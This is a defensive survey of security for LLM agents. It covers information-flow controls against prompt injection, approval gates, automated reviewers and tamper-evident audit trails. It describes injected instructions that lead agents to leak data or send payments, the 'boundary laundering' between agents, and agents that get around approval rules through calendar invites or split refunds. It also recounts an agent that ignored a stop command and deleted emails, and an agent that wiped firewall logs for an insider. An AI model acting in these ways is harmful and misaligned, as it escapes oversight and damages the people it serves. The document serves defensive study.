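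Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to test FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything directly, and ran both with and without policy checks. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging | Average |
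|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

No attacks succeeded because of the policy checks, since even the basic agent let none through once it had them. The checks also prevent agents from completing some tasks, but FIDES recovers part of that loss. With the checks in place, its task completion rate was about eight percentage points higher than the basic agent's on average, and 16 points higher with o1, a stronger reasoning model. But with GPT-4o, the protected agent still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected one.

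AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues reported zero after inspecting the three by hand and dismissing them. They had also labelled every data field targeted by at least one of the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will arrive, and an attacker can exploit a field that the company wrongly marks as trusted.

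Performance on the banking tasks suffered badly. Many of them tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and once the agent has read the file, the policy blocks the payment. The system is working as intended, but the wholesaler's invoice agent would have the same problem because its job is to pay bills that arrive from outside. Comparing the bill with the wholesaler's own order could solve this, because the order gives the policy a trusted basis for the amount. This does not work for tasks without a trusted record.

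### Six narrower designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, so that untrusted input an agent has read cannot trigger consequential actions, and they describe six design patterns for doing this.

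| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Planted text can still change what a call contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model examines each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can still mislead the model about itself |
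| Dual model | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and handles its answers only by reference | The planner cannot adapt to text it does not see |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models, as in CaMeL | Planted text can still change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot draw on the user's exact words |

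In one example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent searches files for the month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. If one model reads all the files, an instruction planted in one of them can make the agent send others to an attacker. Under map-reduce, an isolated model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still cause itself to be wrongly included, but it cannot affect the other files. An attacker could also get a file wrongly included by submitting a fake invoice.

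The wholesaler can combine the patterns and use different ones for different jobs. An agent that only tells suppliers whether their invoice has been paid could use an action selector, the most restrictive of the six, and lose almost no functionality.

### Protection that ends between agents

Several agents can be unsafe together even when CaMeL protects each of them, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They built a system of three such agents and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction.

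The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data and did not change their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third, but the label marking the planted text as untrusted did not cross the boundary between the agents. The third agent therefore treated the whole request as its user's words, added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They ran the agents without CaMeL's policies on arguments, so the test covers only its protection of the control flow.

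The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions from a trusted source and the other for values with their labels. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. In a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The Slack example shows that an attacker who targets the boundary between agents can succeed when each agent only has its own CaMeL, so the last step matters even though the measured difference is small. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest of the five models tested and tended to shrink as models became more capable.

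CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan may run for a long time before CaMeL blocks a forbidden step. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a model of all the paths it could take and checks every path against a set of rules before the first tool call. One rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner, which can repair the plan.

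CaMeLoT can also require something to happen later, which is hard to express as a check on a single call. For example, the wholesaler could require that every rejected payment eventually be reported to the head of accounts. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still can't be checked until the program runs.

### Seven requirements and the one that nothing meets

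No single mechanism covers all of this. Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents and rated ten families of mechanism against each. The families include OAuth, capabilities such as macaroons, information-flow control and sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict a program's access to files and networks). The table shows how many of the ten families received each rating.

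| Requirement | Complete | Substantial | Partial | None | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to the people and agents behind it | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | A chain that continues across companies |
| State explicitly what authority someone delegates | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | A shared way to describe a task |
| Narrow authority at each step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Proof that another company can verify |
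| Limit what a series of calls adds up to | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | Any method that ties the limit to the task |
| End authority when the task ends or changes | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Withdrawal that reaches work already passed on |
| Check each call outside the model | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | A standard that ensures no call avoids the check |
| Keep an audit trail that resists tampering | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Matching of records across companies |

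A "complete" rating means only that a mechanism does everything within its stated scope. Sandboxes are rated complete for checking calls because they can control all access to the machine they protect, but they cannot check whether a payment belongs to this week's run. Two of the reviewers independently assigned the 70 ratings and at first disagreed on nine. The reviewers also proposed the seven requirements themselves and invite criticism of them.

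The fourth row, the weakest, includes the problem of an agent piecing together knowledge from reads that are each permitted. The wholesaler's policy caps what the agent can pay each supplier in a week without approval, which works because payments are easy to add up and the wholesaler can choose a sensible limit. The cap does not meet this requirement for information, which has no such unit. Nobody can set a number for how much the agent may learn about a supplier from emails, orders and disputes before it knows more than its task requires. Labels can keep the result away from certain readers, but they do not limit what the agent works out for someone who may read all the sources.

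A company that runs one agent with a fixed set of tools can meet the other requirements. For that case, Surapani and colleagues consider identity and checks on each call essential, and an audit trail important for compliance. The wholesaler can build those first. Rules for narrowing authority become urgent when it adds sub-agents or lets its agent work with other companies' agents.

### Delay, refusals and unwritten rules

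Delay is the smallest drawback of checking every tool call. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision for the cloud service, excluding network time, and 174 for a local version, each over 1,000 requests. Tool calls usually take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds. At the cloud median, the checks would add about three seconds to a payment run with 60 calls. The benchmark covered roughly 1,000 simultaneous evaluations, and Uchibeke notes that large companies may need more than 10,000 per second.

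Blocking legitimate work is a more serious drawback. When a supplier really has changed banks, the wholesaler's policy blocks the payment until a clerk confirms the new account. That delay is probably worth accepting, because the same rule stops the fraud. Other refusals have no such benefit. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeLoT may reject safe plans because it simplifies loops. In the FIDES tests, the planner sometimes mixed up its variables or made an unnecessary call that lowered the trust level and blocked the rest of the task. Costa and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the underlying model, so better models should reduce them, but they won't help when a task requires the agent to follow instructions in a document that the policy rightly marks as untrusted.

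The hardest part is writing the policy. Fixed rules suit invoice payments because each payment can be checked against existing records of orders, deliveries and confirmed accounts. An instruction such as "Sort out the complaints from this month's suppliers" does not define which actions are permitted. Some ordinary business conditions are also too complex for a single policy in a simple rule language. Uchibeke gives the example of a payment that requires a manager's approval, a recipient in the same jurisdiction and an amount below a 30-day average. Expressing these conditions would need an extended rule language or a combination of several policies.

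Letting a model write the rules saves effort but brings back some of the risk of relying on the model. In CaMeLoT, a model can turn a user's request into formal requirements, and ordinary software then rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. The software cannot confirm that the requirements capture what the user meant. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar concern about PAuth, which derives an agent's permissions from the wording of its task, because a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

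Rules cannot check some decisions. The wholesaler can restrict its agent's mail to confirmed contacts and stop it from revealing one supplier's prices to another. But a message that promises the cleaning company compensation would go to a permitted recipient, reveal nothing confidential and contain no untrusted data. To prevent that promise, the wholesaler would have to give the agent fixed message templates, withhold the mail tool or have someone read each message before it is sent.

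## Human approval before an action and review after it

An approval gate holds an action until a named person allows or refuses it. The wholesaler has one if someone reads each of the agent's messages before it goes out. That person can recognise an unwise promise to the cleaning company even if no rule describes it. But people get tired, and one person may have to answer hundreds of requests a day.

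### What an approval gate has to do

Suppose the agent proposes to pay the shelving supplier €7,400 for invoice 2304. Because the amount is above €5,000, the enforcement point holds the call and passes it to the approval gate.

1. The gate sends the request to someone with the authority to approve it, and the payment waits.
2. It displays the amount and the receiving account from the call itself, next to the order, the delivery and the last confirmed account from the wholesaler's own records. It leaves out the agent's explanation, because a fraudster's email may have shaped it.
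3. It binds the decision to this exact call. The software stores a hash of the tool's name and arguments with the approval, and compares it with the call that finally goes to the bank. If the agent has changed the account number in the meantime, the hashes differ and the payment stops.
4. It lets the approval expire after one use or a short time, such as an hour. Wednesday's approval then can't release a payment on Friday, when the facts may have changed.
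5. It records who decided, when, and what the screen showed.

An approval request can display a tool call accurately and still omit information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent checks suppliers' invoices, and its user allows it to share only the overall totals with an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing what the file contains and what the user originally ruled out.

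The proposed screen quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact transfer, and includes one sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the logged events that support that sentence. Software outside the agent tracks which files came from which sources, so the explanation doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

### Approval tied to an action or to a capability

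A gate also needs a rule for which actions to hold. The obvious kind of rule names a specific action, as in "ask before sending external email". Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, shows how an agent can get around such a rule. The agent adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends that person an invitation containing the meeting's details. Information leaves the company without approval because the rule covers only email.

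Tallam proposes tying approval to a capability, meaning the power to cause a certain kind of effect. A rule that requires approval for anything that transmits information outside the company covers both the email and the invitation. Similarly, a support agent that needs approval for large refunds could give a customer the same money through several small credits or a change to the customer's entitlements. If every action that disburses value requires approval, splitting the refund no longer avoids it.

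This closes routes that a list of named actions would miss, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to determine correctly which effects each tool can have. A broad capability also produces many approval requests. If the wholesaler required approval for every action that spends money, it would have to approve every routine payment. A threshold would reduce the number of requests, but it would need a running total across all the tools that can spend. A list of tools and their effects also can't identify effects that depend on wording, such as a promise of compensation. Tallam measured the core of a policy engine but did not test the full design with a live agent, so the case for it rests mainly on worked examples.

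An approval should not cover a whole capability, even when the capability is what triggers the need for approval. If the head of accounts approves one message to the auditor, the agent should not gain permission to send anything to anyone for the rest of the day. A refusal, however, often needs to cover more than one call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If the head of accounts refuses a payment to the cleaning company, the enforcement point should block further payments on that invoice until a person reopens it. Otherwise, the agent may try another account number.

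### Four hundred calls a day

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 400 tool calls a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review one.

- Reviewing every call: 400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours 20 minutes.
- Reviewing 5% of calls: 20 × 30 seconds = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes.

Thirty seconds is realistic. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed. At 39 seconds per call, reviewing every call would take 4 hours 20 minutes, more than half of a clerk's working day.

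The second choice is feasible, but nobody sees the other 380 calls before they take effect. Which calls go unseen depends on how the wholesaler selects the 20. If it selects the largest payments, the reviewer will not see the change to the packaging supplier's account or the €3,180 payment that follows. If it selects account changes, the reviewer will see that change but not five payments of €4,900 to an existing account. Choosing the selection rule is therefore an authorisation decision, because the rule allows 380 calls in advance. It makes sense to select first the actions that are hard to reverse or that redirect money, and then to consider the amount.

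### Whether people notice a bad request

Reviewers are prone to automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output without enough checking, and to habituation, which means paying less attention to a prompt that keeps appearing. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed apps, and people accepted consent dialogs because the dialogs looked familiar. Explanations can make people rely on a system too much unless they also make its output easier to check. One interface helped people find errors in agents' logs faster but also raised their false confidence.

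Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept those too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, although a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

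An experiment in the later post is stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If the wholesaler's reviewer had to approve all 400 calls in a day, seven-eighths of them would come after the fiftieth. Anthropic sells the automated alternative that it compared with the testers, and the testers had less to lose than someone working on their own code, but these facts are unlikely to explain why the testers let through so many dangerous commands.

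Reviewers did much better in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where their only task was to approve or refuse requests. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
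| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is less certain. The last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Also, far fewer than half of the requests an accounts clerk sees would be unsafe, so the clerk would probably be less alert.

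Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They took about 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or roughly 8 seconds each.

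A second group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40% of excessive actions. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group.

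Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and a user is entitled to extend a task. The head of accounts can likewise approve a payment that wasn't in the original instruction. An approval gate receives the same answer whether the person deliberately extended the task or clicked carelessly.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents use file systems, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

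### Automated reviewers

One response is to have a second model review the agent's requests. Since August 2026, Claude Code has used such a reviewer by default on several of Anthropic's plans. Fixed rules let some low-risk actions through, and a classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks the blocked actions.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and text planted in a document doesn't reach it directly. But the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. Without a provenance label, the classifier at the wholesaler would see the account number in a payment call but couldn't tell whether the agent had found it in the supplier record or a stranger's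 email.

An automated reviewer can block harmless actions and allow bad ones. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block one or two of the wholesaler's 400 calls a day, although the rate may differ for accounting work. Estimates of how many bad actions it misses vary much more.

| Actions under review | Share that the reviewer let through | Reported by |
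|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions (52) | 17% | Anthropic |
| Invented attempts to leak data (1,000) | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers (1,053) | 11% | Anthropic |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the reviewer | 7% | Anthropic |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks (128 scenarios) | 81% | Machine Heart |

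The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The wholesaler's reviewer could likewise mistake "have all invoices paid by Friday" for permission to change the cleaning company's account.

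The 81% figure comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. In the test's tasks, the user's aim was clear, but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. The researchers chose hard cases, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The test also exposed a gap in coverage, because the agent could cause some of the harm by editing files in the user's project, which the system allows without consulting the classifier. A reviewer that checked the wholesaler's payments but not its record changes would have the same gap.

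*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a coding agent's command in an isolated container, records the effects and uses a model to check whether they fit the user's task. If the check fails, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. In one benchmark, ordinary-looking commands called tools that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The method works because the effects stay inside the container, which has no network access. The wholesaler could test a change to a supplier record this way, but not a bank transfer.

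An automated reviewer can replace the person or decide which requests a person sees. Anthropic's experiment supports replacing the person for routine commands. Its automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems carefully themselves rather than relying on the classifier.

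Using a model to filter actions before human review saves effort but doesn't make the person more careful. In Yan's third group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to participants, including all seven excessive ones. These participants still approved the excessive actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Both groups saw the same neutral description of each action. A prompt that also explained the model's concern might work better, but Yan didn't test one.

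Hossain and colleagues suggest a different division of labour, in which software refuses clear violations and people decide cases where it lacks evidence. When their monitor blocked both kinds of case, runs ending in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Sending the uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence stated, might allow some of those tasks to be completed.

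### Sampling and separate duties

Review after the fact can cover calls that never reached an approval gate. If the wholesaler samples a random 5% of the 380 unreviewed calls each day, that is 19 calls, and checking them takes just under ten minutes. This is a poor way to catch a particular fraud, because a single bad payment has only a 5% chance of being sampled. If there are five bad payments, the chance that at least one is sampled is 23%.

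Sampling is more useful for testing the selection rule. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 random calls, which would take about 16 working days to collect, they can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such calls are bad. That could still mean nearly four bad calls a day, and it assumes that the reviewers can recognise a bad call. The wholesaler should therefore also check every account change and every first payment to a new account.

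In a more targeted review, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These rates don't apply to ordinary sessions, and different kinds of users may have chosen each mode. Grading how explicitly the user asked for the action is useful in any such review because it separates a bad instruction from an agent that went beyond its instructions.

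It also matters who reviews the action. Banks use a maker-checker control, in which one person prepares a payment and another releases it. Tallam applies it to agents by requiring approval before any irreversible transfer. With an agent, however, one person can easily end up in both roles. The head of accounts ordered the payment run, so if the gate sends the €7,400 payment back to the head of accounts, nobody independent has checked it. The finance director could approve it instead. For the same reason, the clerk who confirms a supplier's new bank account should not approve the first payment to it.

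Standing permissions need their own review because they accumulate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without an approval prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic's automated mode ignores the broadest ones while it is active. Once a quarter, the wholesaler could list every standing permission, who granted it and when it was last used, and remove any that nobody can justify.

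### Reversing actions and stopping the agent

A review that finds a bad action is more useful if someone can still undo the action. Tallam borrows the saga pattern from database systems, which pairs each step of a long process with another step that compensates for it. Before the agent starts work, the company classifies each action by how far it can be reversed.

| Action | What the wholesaler can do afterwards |
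|---|---|
| Change a supplier's account number | Restore the old number, if the system kept it |
| Send a message | Send a correction, though the recipient has already read the original |
| Pay an invoice | Ask for the money back, with no guarantee of getting it |

Restoring a record may not undo what followed from it. If the agent paid the fraudster while the false account number was on file, correcting the number doesn't recover the money. The wholesaler could hold approved payments and send them to the bank at five o'clock, which would give a reviewer the day to withdraw one. YoloFS, a file system for agents that Wu and colleagues describe, similarly holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until a person has reviewed them.

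Sometimes a user has to stop the agent altogether. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable stop therefore has to work outside the model. The enforcement point refuses all further calls, including those from sub-agents, and an administrator withdraws the credentials.

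Repeated refusals can also stop an agent. Claude Code's automated mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the process ends. The wholesaler could use a similar limit for an agent that keeps trying to pay a closed account. Before restarting the agent, someone has to check which payments went through, or the new run may make them again.

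### Accountability and the rubber stamp

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. An approval gate seems to provide traceability directly, because it records someone who knew about the action, could have refused it and can later explain the decision. Knowing they will be named may also make approvers more careful.

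The objection is that approvers end up agreeing to requests without really reviewing them, which puts their names on decisions that nobody really made. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that practitioners gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. If a clerk approves 400 requests a day and one turns out to be fraudulent, the log shows the clerk's name. This can hide the fact that the manager who set that workload had more control over the outcome.

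The evidence supports the objection for frequent, routine prompts. The objection is weaker when reviewers make only a few decisions and have good evidence for each, since people in experiments have caught most unsafe requests under those conditions. But even with the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four. The wholesaler should not rely on approval alone for anything software can check, such as whether a payment goes to a confirmed account.

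The wholesaler could ask for fewer and larger decisions, for example by having the finance director approve a weekly list of payments. The enforcement point would then refuse any payment not on the list. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should make clear whether an action can be undone. The approver also needs time to investigate and the freedom to refuse without being blamed for a late payment, because pressure to keep work moving leads to quick approvals, just as fatigue does.

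None of these remedies guarantees that the approver will pay attention, so the wholesaler should also test for it. It could use Anthropic's experimental method as a regular control, occasionally inserting a false payment request that can never reach the bank. If the approver accepts most of these requests, the approvals offer little protection, and the wholesaler needs to change the workload, the evidence on the screen or the approver.

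## What an audit trail records and what it can prove

Even a careful approver will let some bad payments through, and the audit trail is the record someone then uses to work out what happened. Tallam distinguishes it from ordinary logging, in which developers record whatever they expect to need for fixing faults. An auditor or a court needs the same fields in every record, no gaps, and a way to detect later changes.

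### A payment that never arrived

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays the shelving supplier €7,400 for invoice 2304 on a Wednesday, after the finance director has approved the payment. Three weeks later, the supplier complains that the money never arrived. A full record of the payment might look like this.

| Field | Entry in record 5117 |
|---|---|
| Task | "Pay this week's supplier invoices", from Monday 09:03 until Friday |
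| Person | Head of accounts, under a personal login |
| Chain of delegation | Head of accounts; main agent; payment sub-agent, for invoice 2304 only |
| Tool and version | Pay invoice, version 3.2, with a hash of its code |
| Arguments | Invoice 2304; €7,400; bank account ending in 0482 |
| Inputs that influenced the call | Invoice number from the supplier's email (untrusted); amount from the order and delivery; account from the list of confirmed accounts (record 4870) |
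| Policy decision | Escalate, because the amount is above €5,000; policy version 12 |
| Approval | Finance director, Wednesday 11:15, with a hash of the call and a copy of the screen |
| Result | The bank accepted the transfer at 11:16, with the bank's reference number |

An ordinary application log might contain a single line about the same payment:

```
Wed 11:16:02  invoice-agent  POST /payments  invoice=2304  amount=7400.00  status=200
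```

The line shows that a program with the agent's credential requested a payment and that the payment service accepted it, but not whether anyone had asked for the payment, where the account number came from, or whether a person approved it. The wholesaler would have little evidence for deciding whether the cause was a deceived agent, a faulty tool, a bad rule or a careless approver.

With the full record, an investigator can rule out most of these quickly. The task covered the invoice, the amount matched the order, the rule for large payments applied, and the finance director approved exactly the tool call that went to the bank. Only the account number remains. Record 4870 shows that a clerk confirmed it the previous Friday by calling a phone number given in the same email that announced the new account. A fraudster had sent the email and answered the phone. The clerk should have called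 the number the wholesaler already had on file, so a stricter policy for the agent would not have helped.

The table combines the fields that Surapani and colleagues recommend with the eight that *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses in a prototype recorder for agents' actions. Tallam wants each record to identify the rules behind a decision, so that an auditor can apply them again to the same facts and get the same answer. The recorded result should come from the bank, because an agent can report that an action succeeded when it did not.

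Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed but leave out the model's reasoning, because it varies between providers and versions, it may contain private material, and a provider's contract may prohibit logging it.

Fixed fields also make a trail easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the evidence. A text search for the policy check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, and one for the delegation behind it returned 13. Only one match in each search was correct. Searching the structured fields returned only the correct record each time. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature audit product, so structured fields might help less in a real investigation.

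### Three records in a chain

A detailed record is weak evidence if the company that keeps it could have edited it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, usually by linking each record to the one before it with a hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here *r_i* is the record, *h_(i−1)* is the hash stored with the previous record, ‖ means the two are joined end to end, and *H* is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every earlier one.

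A toy example shows how the check works. Suppose each record is only an amount in euros. To get each new hash, the toy function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from 0.

- Record 1, €3,180: 31 × 0 + 3,180 = 3,180, which leaves 189.
- Record 2, €7,400: 31 × 189 + 7,400 = 13,259, which leaves 298.
- Record 3, €1,250: 31 × 298 + 1,250 = 10,488, which leaves 518.

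Someone at the wholesaler now changes the amount of the second payment to €4,900 to hide that it needed approval. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start and compares the results with the stored hashes.

| What the forger changes | Stored hashes | Recomputed hashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 189, 298, 518 | 189, 298, 518 | All three match |
| The second amount | 189, 298, 518 | 189, 789, 784 | The check fails at record 2 |
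| The second amount and its hash | 189, 789, 518 | 189, 789, 784 | The check fails at record 3 |
| The second amount and both later hashes | 189, 789, 784 | 189, 789, 784 | All three match |

The toy function would be useless in practice, because adding €997 to any amount leaves its hash unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. But even SHA-256 does not help with the last row, because the formula is public and anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute every hash after the change.

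### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

The forgery in the last row fails if someone has kept the original final hash, 518, where the forger can't change it, because the forged chain ends in 784. Storing the latest hash elsewhere is called anchoring. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that lets operators copy the latest hash to a public log or to storage where nobody can change or delete it. The paper states that only such an outside copy can expose a complete rewrite by a privileged user.

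An anchor also protects the end of the log. If someone deletes the last record, the remaining chain is still valid because no later hash refers to that record. Tallam deleted one random record from a log in each of 2,000 trials, and a bare chain detected 88.2% of the deletions. Every deletion it missed was at the end, so the rate mostly reflects where the random deletions fell. A forger who understands the method would delete from the end. Adding a signed statement of the latest hash raised detection to 100%.

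A company could also keep two versions of its log and show one to the bank and the other to the supplier. Each version would pass the check on its own. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither a hash chain nor the other checks inside the log detected any of ten such forks, while comparison with an anchored hash detected them all.

Where to put the anchor depends on who might later dispute the record. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient. Companies that have agreed on a neutral party can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. If they haven't, a public blockchain makes sense because any reader can check the hash there. Based on measured usage and assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At 400 calls a day, the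 wholesaler would take 250 days to reach 100,000 events.

Anchoring protects only the records written before the last anchor. If the wholesaler sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening at six, an intruder who takes control of the log at five can rewrite most of that day's records. More frequent anchoring leaves fewer records unprotected. A fixed schedule also helps, because the auditor will notice if a hash arrives late.

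### The agent that cleaned up the firewall logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs software updates on a company's devices. The company gives it broad write access to the file system for this purpose. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

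The system did not check the request against the insider's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy. It also did not separate the files the agent needed to update from the records that could later serve as evidence. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete logs or audit records before it proceeds.

The company needed a second copy of the logs on a machine the agent could not reach. With a hash chain and an outside anchor, it could have shown that records were missing, but it could not have recovered them from the hashes.

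By the same reasoning, the enforcement point should write the records in the wholesaler's own trail. If the agent wrote them, planted text that changed a payment could also change the record of that payment. The wholesaler should also make sure that the agent cannot alter the records through any of its tools, such as a file tool with access to the folder where they are stored.

### Signed mandates in Mandato

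An audit trail is easier to interpret if the permission behind each action is a signed document. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a proxy that sits between agents and their MCP servers and combines signed permissions with chained records. The name comes from the mandate in Italian civil law, a contract under which one party acts for another.

In this design, a mandate identifies the principal, the agent, the tools it may use, the limits on their arguments, the conditions and the period of validity. For each permitted tool, the mandate sets whether a call goes ahead, waits for a person, or is forbidden. The principal signs the whole document. If the agent passes work to another agent, that agent's mandate can only be narrower.

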